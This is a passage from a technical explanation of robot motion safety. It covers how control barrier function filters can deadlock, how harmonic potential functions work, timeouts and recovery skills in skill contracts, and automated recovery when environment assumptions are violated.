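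The filter has prevented a collision, but the skill has missed its deadline as a result. This is a good trade for safety, but the plan stops because the sequence rule starts the next skill only after the current one has reached its postcondition. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls this the deadlock problem and notes that guaranteeing safety does not guarantee reaching the goal.

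A safety rate on its own can therefore be misleading. CoBL-Diffusion, a method Chauhan and Garg tested for comparison, kept the simulated drone free of collisions in 99% of runs, more than any other method, but never reached the goal. They attribute the failures to local traps like the one at the barrier.

Engineers can add a requirement to make progress. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a planner for several robots, uses extra barrier functions that require movement towards intermediate points, such as waypoints along a corridor. It also treats the two robots in a pair unequally so that they don't block each other by reacting in the same way.

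Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, combine safety and progress in one function $V$, which is 0 at the goal and 1 at every obstacle. In between, $V$ satisfies Laplace's equation, so its value at each point is the average of the values around it. Such a function has no local minimum in which the robot could get stuck. The filter requires a velocity $u$ with

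$$\nabla V(x) \cdot u \le -k\,V(x)$$

for a constant $k > 0$, so $V$ has to fall at every moment. In a simulated test, an arm used the filter to avoid obstacles that its network had never been trained to avoid.

$V$ can be flat at a point in the safe region, although the researchers describe it as never flat there. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the workspace, $V$ has a saddle point, typically on the side of the obstacle facing away from the goal. At that point the gradient is zero while $V$ is positive, so no velocity satisfies the condition. Close to it, the condition requires speeds that no motor can reach. If an obstacle covers the goal, the method gives the obstacle priority, which is safe but makes the goal unreachable. No filter can guarantee arrival in that case, so the contract needs to specify what happens when the skill stops without reaching the goal.

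### Timeouts and recovery skills

The planner can use the contract's time bound $T$ to detect a stall. If the robot hasn't arrived after 200 steps, the planner ends the corridor skill. A certificate for arrival can reveal the problem sooner. Its function $V$ should fall by at least $\varepsilon$ at every step, so a monitor can raise an alarm if $V$ hasn't fallen for, say, 20 steps. The monitor should wait several steps before raising the alarm because a useful detour round an obstacle can raise $V$ for a while.

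The contract should also list a second possible ending for a skill that times out. ONERA's language allows this. Its example take-off skill for a drone has one successful ending, in the air, and two failures, "grounded" and "emergency". Each failure has its own postcondition: the drone should be on the ground after "grounded" and in the air after "emergency". The planner can then branch on the ending and choose a next skill whose precondition covers it.

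A recovery skill that can start from anywhere in $I$, as the interruption condition requires, can always take over. But its contract may be hard to prove, because failure is already unavoidable from some states in $I$. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s toward the wall from 10 cm away is still in $I$, but no skill can prevent the collision. A filter makes the recovery skill's task easier by keeping the robot in $K$, so the skill's precondition needs to cover only $K$. If the backup controller first brings the robot to rest, the precondition needs to cover only the states in $K$ where the robot is stationary.

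Recovery also has to change something that caused the stall. If a recovery skill moves the robot back from the barrier and the planner runs the same skill again, the robot will slide to the same place. The planner might instead choose another route or a skill that follows the barrier to its end. The planner also needs to limit the number of attempts. With 200 steps for the main skill and 100 for the recovery skill, three attempts and two recoveries take up to 800 steps, or 80 seconds at ten steps a second. The contract for the whole plan then guarantees that within this time the robot either completes the task or stands still in a safe place.

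### Recovery from broken assumptions

All these guarantees end when the environment violates the assumption $A$. Burns and colleagues propose that a planner prepare weaker contracts for this case, but someone has to foresee what might go wrong. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) let the robot revise its assumptions and skills during the task.

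Their program writes the assumptions in temporal logic, for instance "an obstacle in the walkway stays in the walkway". A monitor compares the situation before and after each change and checks whether the change was allowed. If not, the program

1. stops the current skill;
2. relaxes the broken assumption so that it also allows the change that has just happened;
3. looks for a new strategy from the current state;
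4. if there is none, searches for new skills that would make the task possible, using the kind of repair that Pacheck and colleagues developed, and has a motion planner carry them out.

The researchers tested this on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which had to carry a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. In the first test, someone moved a stone to the spot where the robot was about to put a block. The program relaxed the assumption in 0.4 seconds, took 16 seconds to find a new skill that put the block elsewhere, and computed a new strategy in 1.1 seconds.

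In the second test, the robot was halfway to the assembly table with a full cup when the cup became empty, which the assumptions allowed only at the assembly table. The robot could not go on, because a rule forbade bringing an empty cup into the assembly area. It could not turn back either, because none of its skills could start from the middle of the route. The program took 10.7 seconds to find two new skills that led back to the loading table. A recovery skill with a wide enough precondition would have avoided the wait.

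An earlier method would have handled a moving obstacle by asking the user to assume that it eventually moves away while the robot waits. Meng and Kress-Gazit's program doesn't need that assumption, but it adds only the exact change it has observed to its assumptions. If the obstacle moves again in a different situation, that is a new violation, and the robot has to stop again.

Another weakness is that the monitor detects a violation only after it happens. If an obstacle enters the region where the robot is driving, the rule that they must never share a region is already broken when the monitor detects it. The robot also needs a safe way to wait while the program searches for a new skill. A Stretch can stand still, but a drone would need a hovering skill whose contract holds even under the relaxed assumption. The filter has to work with weaker assumptions than the plan does, so that the robot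 can still stop safely when the plan's assumptions fail.
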